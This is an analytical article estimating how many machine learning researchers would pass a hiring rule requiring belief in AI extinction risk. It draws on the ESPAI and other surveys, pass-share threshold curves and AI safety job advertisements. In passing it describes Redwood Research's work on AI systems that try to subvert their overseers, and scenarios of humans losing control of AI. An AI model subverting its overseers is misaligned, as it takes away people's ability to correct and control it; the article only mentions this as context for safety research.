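# How much would requiring belief in AI risk shrink the pool of machine learning hires?

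## What a belief requirement is and which researchers it could exclude

A belief requirement is a rule that candidates must hold a stated view about the danger of advanced AI to be hired. Such requirements appear mostly in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful AI systems from causing serious harm. The field needs machine learning researchers, but far from all of them are worried about such harm.

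Suppose an employer has found 1,000 technically qualified researchers but will hire only those who take AI risk seriously. The number left depends on what the employer means by "seriously" and how it found the 1,000. No survey has measured this number directly, so any estimate has to combine surveys done for other purposes with assumptions about hiring.

### The terms of the estimate

The most measurable version of the requirement uses a number. A person's extinction-risk estimate is the probability that he or she gives to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The threshold is the lowest estimate an employer would accept. The pass share is the fraction of a defined group that meets the requirement, so for a numerical threshold *t*:

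pass share at *t* = (people in the group whose estimate is *t* or higher) ÷ (all people in the group)

If 300 of the 1,000 researchers give 10% or more, the pass share at a threshold of 10% is 30%. The threshold curve shows the pass share at every threshold from 0% to 100%. It starts at 100%, since nobody can give less than zero, and then can only fall or stay level. The curve tends to fall in steps because people favor round numbers, so an employer who asks for "more than 10%" may exclude many people who would have passed at "at least 10%".

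A group's average estimate is a poor guide to how many of its members would pass a given threshold. If nine of ten researchers give 2% and the tenth gives 90%, their mean estimate is 10.8%, but only one of them passes a 10% threshold. The median is more useful, because at least half the group passes a threshold set at the median.

A pass share also has to refer to a specific group. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) samples the widest group, researchers who have published at leading AI venues. The qualified pool is narrower and includes everyone with the technical skill for a given job, whatever they believe and whether or not they would take it. Only some of them are willing to move. The applicant pool consists of those who apply or would respond to an approach.

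The share of people a belief requirement excludes can depend heavily on which group is counted. Take the 1,000 again as the qualified pool, with 300 who pass. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 apply and that 60 of the applicants come from the 300, since people who worry about AI are more likely to want safety jobs. (These figures are invented.) Then 30% of the qualified pool passes, compared with 60% of applicants. The requirement rules out 700 qualified people, but only 40 of them applied.

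### Weak and strong requirements

Few employers would state the belief requirement as a probability. The table lists the main forms it can take, roughly from least to most demanding.

| Requirement | What the candidate must show | Who could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Can explain the case for concern | Knowledge of the argument, with or without agreement | People who have never looked into it |
| Thinks safety research deserves more effort | A view about priorities | People who think the present effort is enough |
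| Finds catastrophe plausible | Willingness to treat the outcome as a real possibility | People who regard it as science fiction |
| Gives at least 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% to extinction | An extinction-risk estimate at or above the threshold | Anyone below it, including people who worry mainly about other harms |
| Has already made career choices on that belief | A job left, a field changed or pay forgone | Concerned people who have not yet acted |

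A researcher can meet one of these requirements and fail another. A thorough sceptic can explain the case for concern, perhaps better than a believer can. A researcher who gives extinction a 2% chance may consider that high enough to justify a change of career, and would then satisfy the last row of the table while failing every numerical threshold in the row above. We therefore cannot use the share of researchers who meet one requirement as an estimate of the share who meet another.

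### What employers ask for

BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, interviewed more than ten hiring managers at AI safety organisations. The managers had trouble finding people who could lead work independently and who also cared deeply about AI risk. They would accept a strong record in another field in place of years of experience in AI safety, provided that candidates had engaged with the subject enough to explain in their own terms why the work matters. Ideally, candidates would also have made career choices to match. This combines the first and last rows of the table, with the last as a preference. BlueDot has some stake in this finding, because it recommends its own free 30-hour course as a signal of motivation.

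The clearest statement of a belief comes from Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) list "mission alignment" first among the qualities they especially want. They describe team members as convinced that AGI could arrive soon, that its dangers are unprecedented and may include human extinction or something comparable, and that the team has a responsibility to act. They also say that members disagree significantly about the details and the best plan. Mission alignment is hard to judge from a CV, so they ask candidates without a relevant job history to write a note explaining why they want to move into the field.

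That criterion requires three beliefs, which can exclude many more people than requiring just one. Suppose 70% of a group accepted each belief, again an invented figure. If the same people accepted all three, 70% would pass. If accepting one had no bearing on accepting the others, about 34% would pass (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If the groups accepting each belief overlapped as little as possible, 10% would pass.

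Google DeepMind's formal advertisement for the same team, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), mentions none of this. It lists a degree or equivalent experience, three years of software or machine learning work, and experience with research teams, with some background in safety research and in training large models preferred. The absence of a belief requirement from an advertisement is therefore weak evidence that the employer doesn't have one.

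METR, a non-profit that tests whether frontier AI models could pose catastrophic risks, is harder to classify. In an old advertisement from around the time it took its present name, *Engineering lead*, METR asked for someone who "is concerned about AI disempowering humanity". Two other advertisements, for roles outside research, include care about catastrophic risk. METR's *Operations Lead* lists it first among the signs of a good fit, and METR's *Chief Information Security Officer* lists it among the required skills. For its main technical role, however, METR (2026) names only research execution and software engineering, and adds that it would rather review a larger pool of applications than miss a promising candidate. That preference may be weak evidence against a belief requirement, since the old advertisement included the same sentence alongside the belief criterion. METR's *Careers*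 mentions behavioural interviews and a work trial of about two days but not what the interviewers look for, so an applicant couldn't tell from it how much belief counts later on.

Other employers ask for an attitude more than a belief. In its job listing *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, Anthropic asks for people who have some familiarity with technical safety research and "care about the impacts of AI". Someone who worried only about AI causing unemployment could honestly claim to care. The interview may be a stricter test. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), all Anthropic candidates go through a culture interview, and one anonymous candidate recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. That question seems to test willingness to accept a loss, which a person could have at almost any estimate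 of extinction risk.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on keeping AI systems safe even when they try to subvert their overseers, looks for "a deep interest in AI safety and mitigating potential risks". A job-board copy of its *Member of Technical Staff* listing includes the same phrase under required skills, so it probably matters in hiring. Deep interest suggests that the candidate at least finds serious harm plausible, but the phrase seems too vague to imply a specific probability.

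The AI Security Institute, the British government's safety body, comes closest to having no belief requirement. It asks for technical skill, a record of good work and a certain working style in *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an advertisement with a June 2026 deadline. It welcomes people from technical AI safety as well as those with broader experience of developing large language models. But it counts training in a safety programme and familiarity with the alignment literature as useful signals. People who already worry about AI are presumably more likely to have both, so even a pure skills test can favour them somewhat.

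None of these employers states a numerical threshold, so any threshold used in an estimate is a disputable interpretation of their words.

### Why 10% and 25% are useful test values

One way to choose the numbers is to look at what the field's leaders believe. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders and prominent thinkers on existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%. These figures are enough to sketch a threshold curve for the leaders.

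| Threshold | Share of the 59 leaders who would pass | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | Lowest answer was 5% |
| 10% | About three quarters or more | Lower quartile was 14% |
| 25% | At least half | Median was 25% |
| 50% | About a quarter or more | Upper quartile was 50% |
| 70% | 15% | 9 of 59 answers |

A 10% threshold therefore requires a view within the field's ordinary range of opinion, towards its cautious end. A 25% threshold requires the view of the typical leader. That is a demanding test which could exclude up to half of the leaders themselves, though an employer might think of it as simple agreement.

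The question did not mention AI, so the answers can include nuclear war or anything else that might end or disempower humanity, and a respondent's estimate for AI alone could not be higher. Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, so that respondent could pass or fail a 10% threshold depending on which outcomes the employer counted. Leaders who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, though the correlation was weak (−0.25 between the expected year and the risk). If the same is true of candidates, the beliefs that DeepMind's team looks for should occur together slightly more often than by chance.

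Critics of the summit objected that its invitations favoured one cluster of opinion, and the organisers cautioned that most people who work on existential risk have already decided that it deserves attention. That would be a serious flaw in a survey of the profession, but it matters less here because the question is what standard committed people might apply to a newcomer. However, nobody has shown that the 59 resemble the people who make hiring decisions.

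### Reasons for and against a belief requirement

Some employers want staff with shared beliefs because it helps them coordinate, and Farquhar and Shah say that their team gets a lot done because its members are on the same page. BlueDot says that the organisations it interviewed, which have fewer than 50 staff, cannot match the salaries of large technology companies and so need people with other motives. That argument does not apply to the whole field, since METR advertises a base salary of roughly $285,000 to $503,000 for its technical staff, and Anthropic $350,000 to $500,000 for alignment researchers. Rich employers worry instead that people will come for the pay, and Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. Defenders of mission alignment add that as organisations grow, staff may exaggerate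 their results or ask for hires they do not need, and that those who care about the purpose are less likely to do so.

One objection to a belief requirement is that it can exclude qualified people, however good their work. An accountant or an infrastructure engineer, for example, can do excellent work without any view on human extinction, and critics of hiring for shared values argue that experience in a similar role predicts performance far better than conviction does. It is also hard to define how much agreement is enough, so interviewers may favor people who sound like themselves. A research team that admits only people who accept its central premise also has fewer members inclined to test it.

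## The share of researchers who pass at each level of extinction risk

The best evidence on how researchers' extinction-risk estimates are distributed is the ESPAI survey. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the latest round, about half the respondents put the risk at 10% or higher, and about a quarter put it at 25% or higher. An employer hiring from a group with the same views would exclude about half of it by requiring an estimate of at least 10%, and about three quarters by requiring at least 25%.

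### How the survey works

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues to take its survey. Since 2023 the venues have been five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal (JMLR). Earlier rounds covered only NeurIPS and ICML. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the team writes to every author whose contact details it can find, and the invitation doesn't mention risk. In 2023 AI Impacts offered participants $50 each.

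For the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, almost a quarter of those who responded, which left the 1,580 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The answers date from December 2024, but AI Impacts published them only in September 2026, so even the newest threshold curve reflects opinions that are almost two years old. The curve also leaves out everyone who didn't reply, and they may think differently.

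AI Impacts fits more questions into the survey by sending most of them to a random subset of respondents, between 5% and 50% of the total, so nobody answers the whole questionnaire. In 2023, an average of 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, so some readers were wrong to conclude from the small number of answers that most people had skipped a question. Because the subsets are random, the people who answer a question should resemble the other respondents. A smaller subset makes the result less precise but does not bias it.

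The extinction questions work in this way. Each respondent gets one of three versions, which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) prints in full. They need short names here:

- The **basic question** asks for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" as a result of future advances in AI.
- The **control question** asks about the same outcome as a result of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
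- The **100-year question** matches the basic question but counts only the next 100 years.

In the 2023 ESPAI, about half the respondents got the basic question and about a quarter got each of the others. They could type any number. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used ranges such as 40–60%, and notes that this makes its results hard to compare with ESPAI's. Free answers suit a threshold curve much better, because a range doesn't show how many answers fall above or below a threshold inside it.

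Almost every respondent also gets the **outcomes question**. Respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The last category is vaguer than the extinction questions, so we use the outcomes question here mainly to check the answers to those.

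### The threshold curve

Pooling the three extinction questions gives the largest 2024 sample. Portfolio reports 1,489 answers with a mean of 18.2%, and says 51% of respondents answered at least 10% and 26% answered at least 25%. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, also reports 1,489 answers, with a mean of 18% and a median of 10%. Both are second-hand press accounts, but their figures are consistent with each other.

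The 51% is an average over three wordings of the question, weighted by how many people received each one, so it is a reasonable figure for an employer who cares about extinction or disempowerment in general and hasn't settled on a cause or a time limit.

The sampling error allows for the luck of who happened to answer. For a pass share *p* among *n* people, the usual 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

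With *p* = 0.51 and *n* = 1,489, this gives 2.5 percentage points either way. With *p* = 0.26 it gives 2.2.

The table extends the curve beyond the two reported points. Every figure that begins with "about" is an estimate, and the limits beside it show how low or high the true figure could be.

| Threshold | Pass share | Sampling error or limits | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | None | True by definition |
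| 1% | About 80% | 51% to 95% | Rough midpoint between the 5% row and the upper limit |
| 5% | About 67% | At least 51% | Interpolation based on the 2023 outcomes question |
| 10% | 51% | ±2.5 points | Reported, 2024 |
| 20% | About 34% | 26% to 51% | Straight-line interpolation |
| 25% | 26% | ±2.2 points | Reported, 2024 |
| 50% | About 14% | 5% to 26% | Straight-line interpolation, 2024 and 2023 |
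| 70% | About 5% | Could be slightly higher | 2023, basic question only |
| 90% | About 2% | 0% to 5% | Straight-line interpolation, 2023 |

The estimate that 67% of researchers pass at 5% relies on an analogy with the 2023 outcomes question. On that question, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes and 38% gave at least 10%. So of the 62% who gave less than 10%, about a third (19.8 ÷ 62, or 32%) still gave at least 5%. On the 2024 extinction questions, 51% gave at least 10% and 49% gave less. If 32% of that 49% also gave at least 5%, that adds 16 points to the 51%, for a total of 67%. The analogy could easily be wrong by several points, since people who have to divide 100% among five outcomes may use small numbers differently.

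The ends of the curve come from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which reanalyzed the public 2023 data and found that the middle 90% of answers to the basic question ran from 0% to 70%. At least one respondent in twenty gave exactly 0%, so at most 95% could pass any threshold above zero. About one in twenty gave 70% or more. The limits in the table assume that these proportions also held for the pooled questions in 2024. If the highest estimates rose along with the rest, the figures for 50% and above are slightly too low.

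The remaining rows are straight-line estimates between known figures. The share who pass falls from 51% at a threshold of 10% to 26% at a threshold of 25%, which gives an estimate of 34% at a threshold of 20%. It then falls to 5% at a threshold of 70%, which gives 14% at a threshold of 50%. The figure at 90% assumes an even fall from 5% to nothing, although Kauk reports that at least one respondent answered 100%. An employer who needed better figures could count them from the anonymised 2023 answers, which AI Impacts has published.

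The curve's steep fall at the low end matters most to an employer. Raising the threshold from 10% to 20% would exclude about 17 more people in every 100. Raising it from 50% to 60% would exclude only about 5 more, because few people would still pass at 50%. Two interviewers who both "take extinction seriously" could end up with very different pools if one requires 10% and the other 20%.

Raising the threshold from 10% to 25% also roughly halves the pool, and by the table's estimate, raising it to 50% nearly halves it again. In a group of 1,000 qualified researchers who shared the respondents' views, 510 would pass at 10%, 260 at 25% and perhaps 140 at 50%. At least half of the leaders who answered the question at the Summit on Existential Security would pass at 25%, about twice the share of ESPAI's respondents. An employer who required the typical leader's view would therefore exclude about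 three quarters of a group like ESPAI's.

### Round numbers

The pass share falls in steps that the table doesn't show, because researchers' answers cluster on round numbers. It barely changes between two popular answers, such as 5% and 10%, and drops sharply just after each one.

The 2023 medians show signs of this clustering. The median probabilities for the five kinds of outcome were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, and the medians on the extinction questions were 5% and 10%. All are multiples of five, which would be unlikely if people chose freely among all the whole numbers.

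The pass share could differ greatly between "at least 10%" and "more than 10%". Suppose that 15% of respondents (an invented figure) gave exactly 10%. Then 51% would pass with "at least" and 36% with "more than", so the stricter wording would exclude almost three in ten of the people who were otherwise eligible. In the 2024 data, 26% of respondents gave 25% or above and the median was 10%, so the share giving more than 10% must be between 26% and about 50%.

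Even the survey's own report is inconsistent about whether these shares include respondents who answered exactly 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) states in its abstract and discussion that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave "at least" a 10% chance to extinction-level outcomes. Its section on the extinction questions instead reports the shares who estimated a "greater than 10%" chance: 47% on the basic question, 51% on the control question and 41% on the 100-year question.

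The control question shows that "10% or more" is the right wording. Its median was 10%, so no more than half the answers can be higher, and 51% cannot have given more than 10%. The exception would be if the true median was slightly above 10% and Grace and colleagues rounded it down, which is unlikely when so many people choose round numbers. The other two results don't settle the question, because their medians were 5%, but presumably all three use the same definition. AI Impacts also wrote "10% or more" in its summary of the 2023 results, and Portfolio's account of the 2024 round uses the Hungarian for "at least". The pass shares here therefore all refer to people at or above the threshold.

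An employer can avoid much of this problem by choosing a threshold between popular answers. Few researchers give answers between 5% and 10%, for instance, so it makes little difference whether a rule requires at least 8% or more than 8%. Such a threshold also helps in interviews, where a candidate who says "about 10%" may mean anything from 7% to 13%. A rule that passes 10.1% but fails 10% would treat that answer as much more exact than it is.

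### Why a median is a poor guide

Reports of ESPAI usually lead with the median, which on the basic question doubled between the last two rounds, from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. The share of researchers who would pass a requirement set at 10% rose far less. The doubled median therefore does not show that researchers became twice as worried, or that twice as many would now meet a belief requirement.

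To compare the two years we need a pooled figure for 2023, which we can get by weighting the three results by the number of answers:

(1,321 × 47% + 661 × 51% + 655 × 41%) ÷ 2,637 = 46.5%

The same method gives a pooled mean of 16.6% for 2023. The table puts these next to the 2024 figures.

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Median, basic question | 5% | 10% |
| Mean, basic question | 16.2% | 18.3% |
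| Mean, three questions pooled | 16.6% | 18.2% |
| Share giving at least 10%, three questions pooled | 46.5% | 51% |

The share who pass at 10% rose by 4.5 points, with a sampling error of about 3.2 points either way. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the rise, but its true size could be anywhere from about 1 to 8 points. The versions of the question may have had different weights in 2024, but this hardly matters, because the pooled share would have been 46.3% if each version had counted equally in 2023.

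The median could double because the middle respondent ranked just below those who gave at least 10%. In 2023, 47% of the 1,321 people who answered the basic question, or about 621, gave at least 10%. The median was 5%, the answer of the 661st person counting down from the highest estimate. If about 40 people had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled, while the pass share at 10% would have risen by only 3 points.

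When answers cluster on round numbers, the median tends to stay at one popular answer while opinion shifts, then jump to the next when the shift reaches the middle person. If the median is 5%, the share who pass at 10% could be anywhere from zero to just under half. If the median is 10%, at least half pass at 10%, but the median doesn't show how many would pass at 15% or 25%.

### Why a mean is no better

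The pooled 2024 mean of 18.2% can't give a pass share either, since a few very high estimates can pull a mean up, but it does have a simple relation to the threshold curve. Someone who answers 30% passes every threshold from 0% up to 30%, which is 30% of all the possible thresholds. Averaged over everyone in the group, this means that:

mean estimate = pass share averaged over all thresholds from 0% to 100%

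The mean is therefore the average height of the whole curve, including at thresholds of 60%, 80% and 95%, which no employer is likely to set. Very different curves can also have the same mean.

The mean answer doesn't determine how many researchers pass at each level. If 1,000 researchers all answered 18.2%, all of them would pass at 10% and none at 25%. If 182 were instead certain of extinction and the other 818 certain that it won't happen, the mean would still be 18.2%, but the same 182 would pass at both levels. ESPAI's respondents also have a mean of 18.2%, and among 1,000 people like them, 510 would pass at 10% and 260 at 25%.

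The 2023 answers were closer to those of the second imaginary group than one might guess from the mean. Kauk gives a standard deviation of 23 percentage points on the basic question, which is larger than the mean of 16.2%. Over half the respondents gave less than 10%, and a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up.

The mean sets an upper limit on the share of people who pass, though it doesn't give the exact share. If the mean is 18.2%, at most about 36% of people can have answered 50% or more, because 36% answering 50% would produce that mean even if everyone else answered 0% (18.2 ÷ 50). By the same reasoning, at most about 20% can have answered 90% or more.

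The two reported pass shares give a stricter limit on how many respondents gave 90% or more. The 25% of respondents who gave at least 10% but less than 25% must contribute at least 2.5 points to the mean, and the 26% who gave at least 25% must contribute at least 6.5. This leaves 9.2 points of the mean. Each 1% of respondents who gave 90% rather than 25% uses 0.65 of a point, so at most about 14% can have given 90% or more. The 2024 figures alone therefore show that only a minority of respondents were nearly certain of extinction, and the 2023 data lower the limit to about 5%.

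The mean equals the average height of the curve, so we can use it as a rough check on the interpolated rows of the threshold table. If we join the table's points with straight lines, the average height is about 20%. If we instead assume that everyone gave one of the answers in the table, so the curve drops to its next value just after each threshold, it is about 16%. The reported mean of 18.2% lies between the two, as it should if the curve falls in steps but has more steps than the table has rows. The check is weak, since other curves would also pass it. But it makes a large error in the upper half of the table less likely, because extra people at 50% or 70% would add a lot to the mean.

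### A fall on the outcomes question

Grace and colleagues report that, on the outcomes question, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% to extremely bad outcomes fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The median was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016. These results give a reason to doubt that the rise from 2023 to 2024 is part of a steady increase in worry among researchers, and that a belief requirement will exclude fewer of them each year.

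Changes in the median were a misleading guide to changes in the share of researchers who pass in both periods. Between 2022 and 2023, the median stayed the same while the share passing at 10% fell by ten points. Between 2023 and 2024, the median on the basic question doubled while the pooled pass share rose by less than five points.

The fall is too large to be sampling error alone, which is about 4.5 points either way on this difference (559 people answered in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023). A change in who took part is harder to rule out. The 2023 round added four venues, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two, NeurIPS and ICML, had very similar opinions to the full 2023 sample. The share of respondents who finished the survey also rose, from 73% in 2022 to 95% in 2023. If people who were less worried about AI were more likely to give up in 2022, the higher completion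 rate would explain some of the apparent fall, but nobody has shown that this happened.

We can't tell whether the pass share on the extinction questions fell in the same way. In 2022 only 149 people answered the basic question and 162 the control question, and AI Impacts had not yet introduced the 100-year question. With samples of that size, a pass share near 50% has a sampling error of about 8 points, enough to hide most of a ten-point change.

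The fall also came as researchers moved their forecasts of HLMI earlier. The year by which they gave it a 50% chance moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, and Portfolio reports 2042 for the 2024 round. While these forecasts kept moving earlier, the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance to a catastrophic result fell on one question and later rose on others. A candidate who expects HLMI soon therefore may not have a high estimate of extinction risk.

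More than half of the respondents who would pass a 5% threshold on the outcomes question expect AI to turn out well on balance. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. This group makes up about 33% of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48), while 57.8% of all respondents gave at least 5%. An interviewer who listened for general pessimism about AI without asking for a probability would probably turn away many of these optimists.

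## How the wording of the question changes the share who pass

Rewording the question can change the size of an employer's pool even if the threshold stays at 10%. In the 2023 ESPAI, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the wording. When another survey asked researchers what worried them most about AI, only about 3% named existential risk. Much of that difference arises because the questions measure different things.

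### Four questions in the same survey

The 2023 ESPAI gives the best evidence on wording, because the three extinction questions went to random groups, whose opinions should differ only by luck. Grace and colleagues report these results for them and for the outcomes question:

| Question | What respondents judged | Answers | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control question | Extinction or similar disempowerment because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 51% |
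| Basic question | The same outcome from AI advances of any kind | 1,321 | 47% |
| 100-year question | The same as the basic question, within 100 years | 655 | 41% |
| Outcomes question | "Extremely bad" long-run effects, assuming that HLMI exists | 2,704 | 38% |

The 51% pass rate on the control question is logically odd, because it should be no higher than the 47% on the basic question. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. A government might also destroy humanity with an AI-designed weapon that it fully controlled. Every outcome that counts for the control question also counts for the basic question, so a consistent person can't think extinction through loss of control is more probable than extinction from AI in general. No single respondent was inconsistent, since each saw only one version.

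Chance might explain the gap. The standard error of a difference between two random groups combines the sampling error of both:

√(0.51 × 0.49 ÷ 661 + 0.47 × 0.53 ÷ 1,321) = 0.024

The 4-point gap is therefore about 1.7 standard errors. If the same share of people would pass under either wording, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5% before they dismiss chance as the explanation. Rounding adds more uncertainty, because the unrounded gap could be anywhere from 3 to 5 points. The figure would be 21% for a 3-point gap and 4% for a 5-point gap.

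The medians suggest a little more strongly that framing affected the answers. The odd result appeared in both 2022 and 2023, when the control question had a median of 10% and the basic question a median of 5%. The 2022 medians are weak evidence, though, because the groups were small.

If framing is the cause, one way it could work is through the conjunction fallacy. People often judge a specific story to be more likely than the general category that contains it, because the detail makes it easier to imagine. The control question gives respondents a story, while the basic question leaves them to think of one.

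Alternatively, some respondents may have misread the control question as asking how likely extinction would be once humans had lost control. Suppose a researcher thinks loss of control has a 20% chance of happening, and that extinction would then have a 50% chance. The researcher should answer 10% (0.2 × 0.5), but would answer 50% after misreading the question. An interviewer can find out which question a candidate answered by asking how they got the number.

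The time limit had a clearer effect. On the 100-year question 41% passed, compared with 47% on the basic question. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time, and a time limit should lower the share if it changes it at all. Even so, the limit excluded few people. If the groups held the same views, 87% of those who pass without a time limit would still pass with one (41 ÷ 47). The 10-point gap between the control question and the 100-year question is far too large to be chance, so the wording had some effect even if it did not cause the unexpected 4-point gap between the control and basic questions.

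The result for the outcomes question is also puzzling, because its pass share was 9 percentage points below the basic question's even though its wording should, if anything, raise the probability. Respondents had to assume that HLMI exists, and extinction was only an example of an extremely bad effect. The answer format is a likely reason for the lower share, since any probability that respondents gave to the extremely bad outcome had to come from the other four. Some may also regard a permanent loss of human power as less than extremely bad, for instance if the machines in charge treated people well.

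That ambiguity matters to an employer who cares specifically about extinction. Nobody knows how much of their probability respondents placed on literal extinction, which AI Impacts lists as a limitation of the survey. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments. A candidate could honestly answer 15% to the basic question while giving 1% to extinction and 14% to disempowerment.

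### Two surveys from before ChatGPT

Two older surveys are still cited in arguments about what researchers believe, but both predate ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest. In late 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, plus people who had taken the 2016 ESPAI. They asked for the probability that HLMI's long-run impact would fall into each of five categories, which were almost the same as those in ESPAI's outcomes question. The median for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 2% among 373 answers (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022).

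At least half of those respondents therefore gave 2% or less, so at most half could have passed a 5% threshold. On ESPAI's version of the question in 2023, 57.8% passed at 5%. The difference may reflect a change of opinion, but the surveys also defined HLMI differently. Most people in the 2019 survey had to imagine machines that could do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. Under ESPAI's definition, machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, which sounds more dangerous. But Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in the overall outlook of respondents who got ESPAI's definition, though that group was small.

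The other survey asked about plausibility instead of probability. In 2022, Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers who published at computational linguistics conferences. According to Grace and colleagues, 327 people took part from a target population of 6,323. Of the respondents, 36% (with a sampling error of about 5 points either way) agreed that, as a "plausible" outcome, an AI system's decisions might lead this century to a disaster "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

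A smaller share passed on this statement than on any of ESPAI's four questions in 2023, even though "plausible" sounds like a weaker requirement than "at least 10%" and a nuclear war need not kill everyone. The difference may be partly due to the population and the year. The statement also covers only decisions made by AI systems, which leaves out people who use AI to build weapons. And "plausible" has no fixed meaning, so an employer who asks whether catastrophe is plausible lets each candidate choose the threshold. One researcher may call a 1% risk plausible because it is worth planning for, while another may not use the word for anything below 20%.

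### How 3% and 51% can both be true

The lowest figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey led by University College London (UCL). The team ran the survey between 20 June and 22 July 2024, inviting 99,516 AI preprint authors and analysing 4,260 responses. They put the response rate at 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts puts it at 4%, which matches the number of responses analysed.

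One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 respondents answered it. The researchers read the answers and sorted them into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. Only 3.4% of answers fell under existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation.

The fairest comparison is with the pooled 51% who gave at least 10% in the 2024 ESPAI, since both surveys took place that year. (The control question in 2023 also came to 51%, by coincidence.) In a group of 1,000 researchers who matched both results, 510 would give at least a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and 34 would name existential risk as their main worry. Even if all 34 were among the 510, the other 476 would name a different main worry.

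Those 476 people's answers can be consistent. Someone can give extinction a 10% chance over the long run and also be nearly certain that AI will spread false information next year. That person can mention only one of these in answer to the open question, and its wording leaves unclear whether to choose the worst harm, the most likely or the soonest.

ESPAI respondents show the same pattern. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern according to 86% of them. Grace and colleagues ranked the eleven scenarios by how many people chose "extreme", and the one in which a powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe came only seventh.

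An open question also divides the answers among so many categories that no single worry can get a large share. Malicious use was the most common, and a rule that candidates must name it would still exclude nearly nine in ten. The share for existential risk also depends on how answers are sorted. O'Donovan and colleagues counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk, although ESPAI's questions explicitly include disempowerment. Together, these five categories cover between 4% and 12% of answers, depending on how many answers fall into more than one.

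The UCL question is like asking a candidate "What worries you about AI?" and waiting to hear whether extinction comes up, while ESPAI's questions ask for a probability. An employer who used the first method to enforce a 10% threshold could turn away 476 of the 510 people who meet it. The loss would probably be smaller in a real interview, since candidates for a safety job can guess what the employer hopes to hear, but those who guess correctly do not necessarily believe what they say.

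### How bad and how soon

If an employer asks about "catastrophe" instead of extinction, the share who pass can be much higher or much lower, depending on how "catastrophe" is defined. Two recent expert panels show how much the answers can differ.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study conducted in late 2025 with 272 participants. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. This one covered 24 AI risks. For each risk within their expertise, experts judged how likely it was to cause harm at each of five levels by 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. If governments and companies took no extra precautions, the average probability of catastrophe was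 at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, including dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and false or misleading information (12.8%). Even with practical, cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10%.

In late spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked its panel how likely AI was to cause the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the Greek news site insider.gr, which was relaying a Bloomberg article.

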